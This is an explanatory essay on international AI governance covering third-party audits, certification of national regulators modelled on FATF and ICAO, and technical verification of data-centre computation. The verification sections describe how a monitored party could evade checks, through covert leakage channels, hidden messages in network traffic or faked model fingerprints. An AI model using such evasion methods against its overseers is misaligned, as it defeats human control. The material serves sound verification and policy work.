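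Most foreign governments would never see the full audit report. Under the plan, it would go to the company's board, its senior executives and sometimes a regulator, while the public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. METR tried something similar when it read an unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document so that it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. What such reviews would make public is already disputed in the United States, according to an October Reuters article cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

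A summary of the release claim would be useful abroad if it stated the assurance level, the models covered and anything the company refused to show. Auditors in other fields draw unfavourable conclusions when a client withholds evidence without a good reason, and the same rule would help in AI audits. The summary also needs an expiry condition, because a software update can make an audit misleading within days. A ministry with a six-month-old summary would need to know if the auditor had withdrawn it, and an incident channel between governments could carry withdrawal notices.

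A government can accept a foreign auditor's factual findings and still decide for itself whether the results are good enough. For example, a regulator in Brussels could accept an American auditor's finding that a company ran its hacking test and got a certain score, but apply a stricter threshold. This is probably the easiest kind of recognition to negotiate, because each government keeps its own rules.

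Independent assurance requires auditors who would reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Such agreement can't be assumed, since three government institutes got different arithmetic scores from the same model in 2024. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies and coordinates with regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions. An equivalent for AI could let several governments appoint and remove its board members, and its standards could vary between countries.

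Recognition will probably come first among countries whose auditors already work together. The EU's rules may encourage it. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), some people read the EU's AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice as implying a need for independent auditors. Recognition involving China is much further off. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese frontier model that had been tested by outsiders before release, and all the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or Britain. Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework mentions third-party audits, though, so the idea is not foreign to Chinese developers.

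### Countries with few auditors

Auditors are scarce everywhere. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. These organisations could not meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for an audit at the highest levels of assurance.

Poorer countries have far fewer experts to draw on. For *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a Partnership on AI report of February 2026, Talita Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. The report also compares government funding for this work. The United States gave its AI safety institute $82 million in 2025, Britain $65 million, the EU $51 million and Canada $36.5 million. The initial allocations for trust and safety were about $7 million in Brazil and $2 million in India. At the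 prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, India's allocation would buy at most two audits at AAL-2, or three to six at AAL-1.

Equipment is scarce too. The United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI chip clusters, China has 15 per cent, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. Renting chips from Google costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month. A Stanford evaluation of 30 models cost $38,001 in access fees for the closed models and took an estimated 19,500 hours of chip time for the open ones. A national institute could afford such an evaluation occasionally, but many universities and civil society groups could not.

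Foreign audits only partly fill the gap, because auditors in one country may not test for what worries people in another. For example, a standard test of social bias covers race, religion, gender and several other categories but omits caste. Before running any experiments, evaluators adapting it for India had to review the question templates by hand, have people check that they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and devise new measures.

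Laws can make this local work more expensive. To satisfy data protection rules, an AI research centre in Kenya had to combine blockchain cryptography with federated learning, which leaves data on the devices where people created it. Removing names and other identifying details might have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost. Evaluators outside the United States may find that American law prevents a company from giving their government the content of users' messages, even anonymised, unless the two countries have a suitable agreement.

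A poor country also has less power to demand an audit. The EU faced threats of tariffs over its AI Act, and Dias points out that a government dependent on foreign aid would find such threats much harder to resist. Such a government may also have little say over the standards, since 118 countries had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

These countries therefore have the strongest practical reason to recognise foreign audits. They could rely on those audits for the model and spend their own money on testing it in local languages and checking the organisations that use it. Dias similarly suggests that countries unable to test models begin with organisational practices and professional expertise. Singapore has shown how foreign specialists can help. In 2025 it paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 testing firms. One of these firms, a Canadian-Swedish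 company, worked with a Taiwanese recruitment business to adapt international standards to Southeast Asian requirements.

Recognition could also do harm if richer countries write the conditions. Strict professional requirements would make audits easier to trust across borders, but Dias warns that they could put local assessors out of business, because many lack internationally recognised credentials. Even with access to better audits, a country might then lose the few people who could judge whether those audits suited its needs.

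### Will auditors just tick boxes?

The usual criticism of audits is that companies learn to satisfy the auditor and stop thinking about the danger. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition between auditors makes this worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-certified credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency refused the top grade. Scholl expects AI auditors to behave the same way, because lenient ones would gain customers immediately while the penalties might come a decade later.

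Brundage and colleagues accept that this could happen. They would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let auditors choose their methods, follow unexpected leads and keep their tests secret, so that a company could not prepare for a known checklist. The oversight body would inspect the auditors' work, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

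Repeating audits is the best part of this reply because it would let the overseer discover a lenient auditor within months, before a disaster. This addresses Scholl's worry about delay. The freedom to choose methods makes an audit harder to game, but also harder for a foreign government to compare with others. A rival that already suspects favouritism would probably prefer a fixed checklist.

The reply also depends on the quality of the standard. If the developer's hacking test is too easy, an auditor can confirm that every model passed it and the public will be no safer. The authors therefore want auditors to judge companies against both their own promises and the industry's best practice. But that practice is weak, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the test setting.

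Accounting, the authors' main model, gives only partial support. They concede that conflicts of interest and a preoccupation with procedure persisted after the reforms that created the PCAOB. Penalties can also be small. The accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000, less than the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit. Withdrawing accreditation would hurt an AI auditor much more, because it would lose all its future fees. But Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. Only a handful of organisations can audit frontier AI, so an overseer would face the same problem from the start, and its threat to close one down would not be very credible until others could take over the work.

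## Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

Deep audits of every frontier developer would need more experts than exist, and rival governments would refuse entry to many of those experts. Another option is to let governments oversee their own companies and have an international body judge whether each state regulates AI properly. The body's members would trade AI technology freely only with states that pass. Researchers call this jurisdictional certification.

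In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms. They left out military AI because they expected agreement on it to take longer. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. He sees little hope that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but thinks governments could set up a standards body within months.

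### From a standard to a trade restriction

The body's members would first agree standards for national regulation. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested that each state should license three things:

- models trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform
- companies that train models above some such amount
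- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which would have to refuse service to unlicensed AI companies

Trager's newer examples are closer to the worries of 2026. States would ban the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and would require developers to undergo third-party safety evaluations. They would let AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement only if people strictly supervised the process and could stop it.

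Assessors would then compare each country's law with the standards and examine whether its regulators apply the law. If a standard required developers to report serious incidents, for example, the assessors would check whether national law imposes that duty, whether the regulator has the staff to investigate, and whether it has ever penalised a company for failing to report. The body would certify countries whose law and enforcement both satisfied it and list the others as non-compliant.

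Members could enforce the list through trade, by refusing AI products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries and by no longer selling those countries chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. Trager names some of the suppliers: the Netherlands makes the machines that print circuits on advanced chips, Germany makes the optical equipment for those machines, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan provide chipmaking materials.

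Sanctions usually have a free-rider problem, because each country would prefer others to give up the trade. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the restrictions a condition of a country's own certificate. Suppose a certified country does 80 per cent of its AI trade with certified partners and 20 per cent with a listed country. It would lose the 20 per cent by keeping the restrictions, but the 80 per cent and its certificate by dropping them, so it will keep them. But if a partner that accounts for 40 per cent of its trade leaves the scheme, the country would lose 60 per cent by keeping the restrictions and only 40 per cent by dropping them, so it has a reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few large markets could set off such a cascade.

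The plan appeals to states with leading developers mainly because it protects secrecy. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign officials would have less chance to learn how the best models work. For states that cannot afford a regulator, the new organisation could monitor companies on request. In support of this service, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company. He said that if a sign showed that the building's owner had inspected the lift, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". This is also a fair objection to the rest of the plan, in which the United States and China would each inspect their own companies.

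### Finance

The closest model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, and its membership has since grown from 16 to 40. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. The FATF has officials from other member countries review each country's laws and authorities, rather than sending inspectors into banks. It calls this process a mutual evaluation.

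According to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, the reviewers judge a country's technical compliance and effectiveness separately. For technical compliance, they check whether the country has the laws and institutions that 40 recommendations require. For effectiveness, they examine 11 outcomes, such as whether banks and other businesses prevent money laundering. They rate effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low. Even a country rated "moderate" still needs major improvements, according to the definition in a guide from Isle of Man GSC.

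Countries do much better at passing satisfactory laws than at making them work. The share with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). But 97 per cent of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate effectiveness in preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector, the Australian outlet FST reported. In October 2026 the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had received the lowest rating.

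FATF can put a country with serious failings on its "grey list", which means the country has promised to fix them by agreed dates. Bulgaria made this promise in October 2023, with a ten-part plan that included an accurate register of who really owns companies and better investigations of large-scale corruption. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), members decided in June 2026 that Bulgaria had substantially completed the plan and that assessors should visit to check. They removed Bulgaria from the list on 30 October, three years after its promise. Haiti has been trying to get off the list since June 2021 and has missed every deadline.

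The blacklist is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that the FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. For Myanmar, it asks only that banks examine customers and transactions more closely, but it will consider countermeasures if Myanmar makes no further progress by February 2027.

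### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, grew out of a conference in Chicago in late 1944. The American delegation wanted free competition in the air, while the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The two sides never really settled this, but they agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* quotes the mayor of New York joking that "everybody is against bad weather." ICAO's standards now fill 19 technical annexes, and national regulators enforce them.

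ICAO audits national aviation regulators, examining eight areas of a state's safety oversight. Five concern rules and organisation, and three concern what the state does in practice, such as licensing and resolving safety problems. The auditors can demand information, and they can declare a "significant safety concern" if a state may be unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly, but ICAO itself does not ground airlines.

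Governments enforce the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) on one another. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether countries meet them, and can ban a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the requirements for issuing them are at least as strict as ICAO's. Countries that struggle to meet the standards also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff in training Kyrgyz officials, and the country resolved its safety concern.

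| | Finance (FATF) | Aviation (ICAO) | Proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | 40 recommendations on law; 11 outcomes | Eight areas of safety oversight | National AI law and how regulators apply it |
| Bad result | Grey list or blacklist | Significant safety concern | Listing, or no certificate |
| Who acts on it | Banks, investors and their regulators | Foreign aviation authorities | Trade and export authorities |
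| What the country may lose | Capital and banking services | Access for its airlines | Chips, cloud services, models and customers |

Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried many thousand times more passengers. Not all of this improvement is due to ICAO, because aircraft, engines and radar also improved enormously, and airlines would have wanted safer planes even without audits.

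### Whether the lists change anything

The FATF's influence is usually explained by the effect of a listing on investors: it frightens them, and governments reform to win them back. According to *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), this requires the organisation to be a credible judge and the listed country to be competing for capital. Under those conditions, banks and investors may punish the country without being ordered to.

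Grey-listing does seem to reduce capital inflows. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), found a large fall after a country joined the list. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year. The study also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. A country's long-standing weaknesses would not suddenly worsen on publication day, so this comparison makes it more likely that the listing caused the drop.

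Even when a listing drives away capital, that loss may not be why governments reform. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a working paper by Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), reported results that question the market explanation. Investors may withdraw some money while ministers reform mainly because a listing embarrasses them, or because officials from other countries keep returning with a list of unfinished tasks. If embarrassment and persistent review are the main reasons governments reform, a body that certifies countries' AI practices could be useful without any trade restrictions, but it would be weak without them if the main reason is lost capital.

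The lists also harm people whom nobody meant to punish. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines in the billions, and Trager writes that banks often stop doing business in blacklisted countries. The FATF says its standards do not envisage banks cutting off whole classes of customers, and it asks governments to protect remittances and humanitarian aid. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* attributes a contraction of the global banking network to efforts to reduce financial risk and illicit finance. About a third of world trade depends on bank financing, so honest exporters can lose business too.

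Cloud companies would probably behave like banks. If they risked a large fine for serving one dangerous customer in a listed country, their cheapest option would be to serve nobody there, including hospitals and universities.

The FATF's effect on crime itself is even less certain. Trager now calls the FATF highly effective at changing the behaviour of states, and the laws of many countries support this. In 2023, however, Trager and colleagues conceded that trends in money laundering, and therefore the FATF's effectiveness, are inherently hard to assess.

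### Reading a law and judging a regulator

Trager argues that compliance with AI standards would be easy to verify because laws are public. Inspectors would not have to visit California to find out whether the US government requires companies to report AI incidents. This is true of a simple legal duty, but many countries do not regulate AI that way. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* reports that Singapore has no comprehensive AI statute and relies on voluntary frameworks, testing tools and sector-specific rules, while India has non-binding guidelines that build on existing law. An assessor would have to decide whether such combinations of measures achieve as much as a statute.

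Some of the law is also secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often do not publish those rules, so an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Certification of civilian regulation would leave out the same areas, and a state could put a sensitive project beyond its reach by transferring it to the armed forces.

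Enforcement is much harder to judge, as the FATF's results suggest. Financial reviewers can count prosecutions, confiscations and reports of suspicious transactions, but an AI regulator may supervise only three or four frontier developers and penalise one of them in six years. That could mean the developers are careful or that the regulator misses nearly everything. In a country without a frontier developer, such as Kenya, reviewers would have almost no enforcement record to assess.

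Finance also leaves evidence abroad, because when dirty money crosses a border, a bank on the other side has its own record of the payment. That record can contradict the first country's claims about its supervision. Training a model inside one company's data centre may leave no such record. The reviewers would depend on what the regulator told them, so they could expose a lazy regulator more easily than one that was helping its developers cheat. Trager partly addresses this by suggesting that the body could receive data from companies that supply computing to frontier developers, and that developers could agree to share information directly.

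### Keeping up with the technology

The FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Trager thinks an AI body could respond to incidents as quickly. Evaluating countries takes much longer than writing rules. The FATF's current round of evaluations will take six years, and earlier rounds took ten on average. Even on a six-year cycle, a country that passed an AI review in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, might not be reviewed again until 2028. An AI body would need to review the few states with frontier developers much more often, perhaps every year, but could review the others less often.

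Numerical thresholds become outdated especially quickly. If a new method cuts the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of ten, a model that used to require 10²⁴ FLOP now requires 10²³, and its developer no longer needs a licence under the 2023 example. The body would have to know about the method to adjust the threshold, but the state where it was invented would be reluctant to tell an organisation that includes officials from rival states. Trager and colleagues suggest that states could recommend a stricter standard without giving the technical reason, but admit that this would be less persuasive.

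In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026), who chaired the FATF's risk group, wants independent panels to judge companies as well as states by real-world outcomes. Wagman would avoid prescribing technical methods because they would be obsolete within months. Judging by outcomes works well for frequent harms, such as fraud or harm to children from chatbots, but badly for a catastrophe that has not happened, because a reckless country and a careful one would have equally clean records until it did. For those risks, the panels would still have to look at methods, such as whether developers test for the danger and what they do with a bad result.

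The trade restrictions are also harder to apply to software. Authorities can refuse to let a foreign aircraft land, but users can reach a foreign model over the internet or download an open one. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to deal with this. Their import rule is even more demanding, because it covers goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. Taken literally, it could bar a washing machine because its designer used a chatbot from one of those countries. A rule limited to selling AI services and renting computing would leave more gaps, but customs officers would find it easier to understand.

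### Who ends up on the list

Neither FATF list in 2026 includes China or any G7 member. The grey list consists mostly of poorer or smaller states, including Haiti, Yemen, Nepal and Bolivia. This may not be favouritism, since countries at war or without money tend to have weak regulators, and Bulgaria, an EU member, and wealthy Monaco both spent more than two years on the list. But there is little evidence of whether the members would ever list one of the powers that run the system.

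The FATF does at least review the United States. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that members adopted their evaluation of the country in October and that the FATF will publish it in December. An AI body could do the same, and a frank public report on American or Chinese AI regulation would be useful even if it led to no listing.

Politics would interfere more in AI than in finance or aviation. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want aircraft to land safely, but their interests in AI diverge, and each might use the certifying body to learn about the others' best companies. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would make those states more willing to join, but it would also put the states that most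 need checking on the board that decides which states are certified.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would join

Trager thinks both countries are likely to join the scheme, especially if their trading partners do. Neither makes everything it needs for advanced AI, and both want foreign customers. If enough suppliers and customers belonged to the scheme, each country would lose more by staying out than by meeting its standards. The two governments would not have to trust each other or make concessions to each other, which is an advantage over a bilateral treaty.

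The partners would find it difficult to carry out the threat. Listing the United States would require the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to withhold equipment and materials from a country that helps defend them. The EU has already faced tariff threats just for regulating AI at home. These governments might prefer to lower the standards until the United States passed, which would leave the certificate worth very little.

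Threatening to withhold chips has less effect on China because the United States and its allies already restrict its access to the best ones. Earlier controls did not stop Chinese development either. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, notes that within a year of tighter American controls the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. A promise to relax the controls after certification would probably do more to persuade Beijing than a new threat. But Washington would have to agree, and it sees the controls as part of a race with China.

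Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The first point also applies to certification. Beijing is much more likely to accept standards that both countries could meet without changing their relative position, such as a duty to report incidents, than limits on training that would preserve the American lead.

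The United States and China also each have an alternative. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body under American leadership, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries. *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (Ramos, 2026) describes it as a turning point, though not the one the world needs. The organization concentrates on spreading AI to developing countries and does not certify anyone. If it started certifying countries, a country that failed one bloc's review could seek a certificate from the other, and a listing would lose much of its effect.

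### What middle powers could demand

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think middle powers, which are states with large markets or important industries but no leading frontier developer, should act without waiting for Washington. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. They want a joint agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

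LaForge and Orr's condition applies to companies, whereas Trager's applies to countries. Under Trager's plan, an American developer that passed every test could still lose its customers in Brazil because Congress had not passed a law. The developer would have a strong reason to lobby for that law but could not fix the problem itself. Under LaForge and Orr's plan, it could keep those customers by accepting the tests and audits, even if Congress did nothing. This would also reduce conflict between the middle powers and the US government. However, the middle powers would again have to check companies, despite the shortage of auditors, and would learn little about models that the developer uses only in-house.

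Amir doubts that middle powers can enforce much. They can convene rivals and draft neutral standards, but Amir expects the standards to succeed only where each side benefits from following them whatever the other does. Middle powers' dependence on foreign models supports this doubt. When the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models, its customers abroad lost them too. A country that bars an American model likewise cuts off its own hospitals and businesses, and this would hurt a small country more than the company. A coalition that included the EU, India and Japan would have much more leverage, since few developers would want to give up all of those customers.

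The "ICAO for AI" proposed in Regroup Playbook would exclude trade. Following the approach of the 1944 aviation negotiations, all countries would agree on safety rules, while export controls and access to computing would be left to smaller deals. This would be easier to negotiate, but the body would lack Trager's main means of enforcement. Aviation suggests a compromise, because ICAO sets standards and audits states while each government decides whose aircraft to admit. Middle powers could likewise help write common AI standards and fund reviews of national regulators, and each could then use the results to set its own conditions for market access.

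Incident reporting would be a sensible first standard because the law is simple enough to compare between countries and would not slow either leading power down. It is also one of the few areas where foreigners have evidence of how well another country's regulator works. If an agent breaks into a server in Australia and the victim discovers it before any report arrives, reviewers can raise the case with the regulator that should have received the report.

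## Proving what a declared data centre has computed

A training run inside one company's data centre leaves no record abroad for foreign reviewers to check. Engineers are trying to create such a record without revealing the company's models, data or code. An AAL-4 audit would also need this kind of evidence. The engineers' methods work only for chips that a state has declared and allowed others to monitor, so they would not cover a secret data centre.

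The technical literature calls the party being checked the prover and the party checking it the verifier. In the hardest case, each is a government acting together with all its companies, and the prover wants to break the rules without getting caught while the verifier wants to steal the prover's secrets.

### Three claims

The hardware engineering firm amodo gives three examples of claims that an agreement to slow AI development might depend on:

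- These chips only serve a model to users and do not train one.
- The model they serve is the one that passed certain tests.
- Training follows agreed code and data.

To check any of them, the verifier has to know which computation turned which inputs into which outputs. When chips serve a model, they turn prompts into answers while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. If the verifier can reproduce the answers from the prompts and the tested weights, the chips were serving that model. Training changes the weights, so the verifier checks that each step produces the new weights by running the agreed code on the old weights and a batch of agreed data.

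*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. The verifier has to establish that the declared computations happened as described, that the models, data and code have the required properties, that known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody is hiding a large data centre. A prover who wants to cheat will choose the part that is easiest to evade, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part. For example, a perfect record of the outputs from half the chips would be of little use if the verifier did not know what the other half were doing.

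### From declaration to verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest description of a complete scheme. The scheme is meant for rival states and for chips already in use. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

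Suppose a company in state A serves an approved model, and state B wants to confirm that the company's chips do nothing else. A first declares the chips and how they are connected. Guards, sensors and inspections then have to ensure that information can enter or leave only through cables that both sides know about. The group of chips monitored this way can be as small as a few hundred for serving, but for training it may have to include the whole cluster, or B may need to monitor the much faster links inside the cluster.

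B next attaches network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that engineers can add taps to existing data centres at several levels of the network. Taps are common in other industries. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its stock exchange's traffic.

The taps compute a cryptographic hash of each portion of the traffic and send B only the hashes. A hash is a short string that would be completely different if one character of the traffic changed, and nobody can work backwards from it to the traffic. B stores the hashes and A stores the traffic. If B later asks for a particular portion, A has to produce the original, because anything else would give the wrong hash. A matching hash shows only that A has not altered the record since the taps hashed it, so B still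 has to find out whether the computation behind it was allowed.

A needs to be sure that B's taps send out nothing except hashes. An optical splitter gives A an exact copy of the light going to B, and A recomputes the hashes to check that they match. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which inspectors from both sides can examine under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that uses this principle and also removes places in the network traffic where A could hide messages. Neither state has to trust a processor made by the other. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

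Weeks or years later, B selects some of the hashes at random. A sends the matching traffic, and its description of each portion, to an isolated room inside A's data centre. The room holds three small computer clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each cluster checks that the traffic matches the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the result with A's record.

Repeating a large model's work requires fast chips, which B may not trust even in its own cluster. B can use a very simple computer of its own to give such a chip the inputs but not the result A claimed. Without that result to copy, the chip can match it only by doing the computation.

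Finally, the clusters compare conclusions, and a verdict leaves the room only if the conclusions match. If every check passes, the verdict may contain only the hashes that were checked. If A cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed. A failed recomputation is more ambiguous, because A may have lied or the equipment may have made an error. A disagreement between the clusters must also be investigated.

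The 2025 study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya's arrangement reduces the problem to one guarded room in which each side trusts a different machine. But Cankaya lists as open questions how to install those machines, supply them with power and connect them to the outside without creating a leak.

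Leaks are much more dangerous for A than for B. Cankaya thinks engineers can limit hidden communication out of a data centre to less than a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate it. At one kilobit per second, sending out an 810-gigabyte model would take about 205 years, which is slow enough to stop A from smuggling out a secretly trained model. But a page of text describing a new training method might take less than half a minute to leak, so the room where B's machines handle A's secrets needs far stricter protection than the rest of the building.

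### Three hundred random checks

Recomputing everything would require a second data centre, but checking a random sample takes much less computation. If a share *p* of the recorded segments breaks the rule and B checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With violations in 1 per cent of segments, each check has a 99 per cent chance of missing. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, so B finds at least one violation with a probability of 95.1 per cent. Cankaya gives the figures for other samples:

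| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of segments break the rule | Chance if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

B needs the same 300 checks whether the data centre produced a million segments or a billion, but 1 per cent of a larger data centre is a bigger violation. If the segments represent equal amounts of computing, 1 per cent of a data centre with 100,000 chips is equivalent to 1,000 chips used full-time for cheating. To catch the equivalent of 100 chips with the same confidence, B needs about 3,000 checks.

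Fewer checks may be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier example of two states, restraint was the better choice for a state that trusted its rival once the chance of detection exceeded one half. B reaches that level with 69 checks if A cheats in 1 per cent of segments. Repeated audits also raise the chance of detection. A state that cheats in 0.1 per cent of segments has a 26 per cent chance of being caught in one audit of 300 checks, but a 97 per cent chance over 12 such audits.

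The formula assumes that the records are complete, that A committed to them before B chose the sample, and that A could not predict the choice. It also assumes that each check detects any violation in the segment it examines. If a check detects only half of the violations it encounters, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of detecting at least one, and B needs about 600 checks to raise that to 95 per cent.

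False alarms are harder to deal with. If one honest segment in a thousand fails to reproduce because of a harmless fault, an audit of 300 segments has a 26 per cent chance of flagging an innocent state. B could ignore isolated failures, but then A could explain away real violations as faults. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. The draft cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

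A clean audit means that a state breaking the rule in at least 1 per cent of segments would have passed no more than about 5 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that A has complied. Sampling is therefore a good way to look for a long training run, which leaves many suspicious segments, but a poor way to look for one forbidden request. If A answers a single question about biological weapons among a million segments, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it.

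### Proving which model produced an answer

Recomputation is complicated because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. AI chips round their calculations, so the result depends slightly on the order in which they add numbers, and that order depends partly on how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, even though the software was set to always choose the most likely next word.

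DiFR can tell this harmless variation from a different model or setting. At each point in an answer, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a number called a seed, so a verifier who has the seed can reproduce it exactly. The verifier then computes a gap for each token:

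gap = (score + noise of the token the verifier would pick) − (score + noise of the token the provider reported)

The verifier computes all these scores on its own machine. Suppose the highest-scoring token has a total of 12.40. If the provider reported a token with a total of 12.38, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A token with a total of 9.10 would give a gap of 3.30, which is much more suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from machines whose reports are known to be accurate.

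In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version with its weights compressed to 4-bit numbers. Verifying an answer is often three to five times faster than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once instead of token by token.

This is direct evidence that users get the model that passed the tests. Providers sometimes fail to ensure this, in some cases by accident. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies serving Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, matched the reference version's use of tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. A fault in Anthropic's service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts also went unnoticed for weeks.

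DiFR was less precise when the verifier had to accept results from several types of chip. For one model, honest results then varied so much that a small change in the amount of randomness became hard to detect. A related method takes compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and can recognise the 4-bit version from two tokens. However, it shows only that the model could have processed the text. The provider might have generated the text some other way and then run it through the approved model to get valid fingerprints.

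Cankaya thinks exact reproduction is possible without slowing the original service. The prover would have to record the type of chip, the precise weights, the software versions, how the model was divided between chips, and how many requests were processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model. If it works on frontier models, it would remove most of the false alarms that make sampling awkward.

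### Proving that chips did not train

A data centre that serves a model could also use spare capacity for secret training, and B would not discover this by recomputing a few answers. B needs to account for all the data that leaves the data centre. If A's chips can send out only answers that B can reproduce from the approved weights and users' prompts, the results of secret training have to stay inside.

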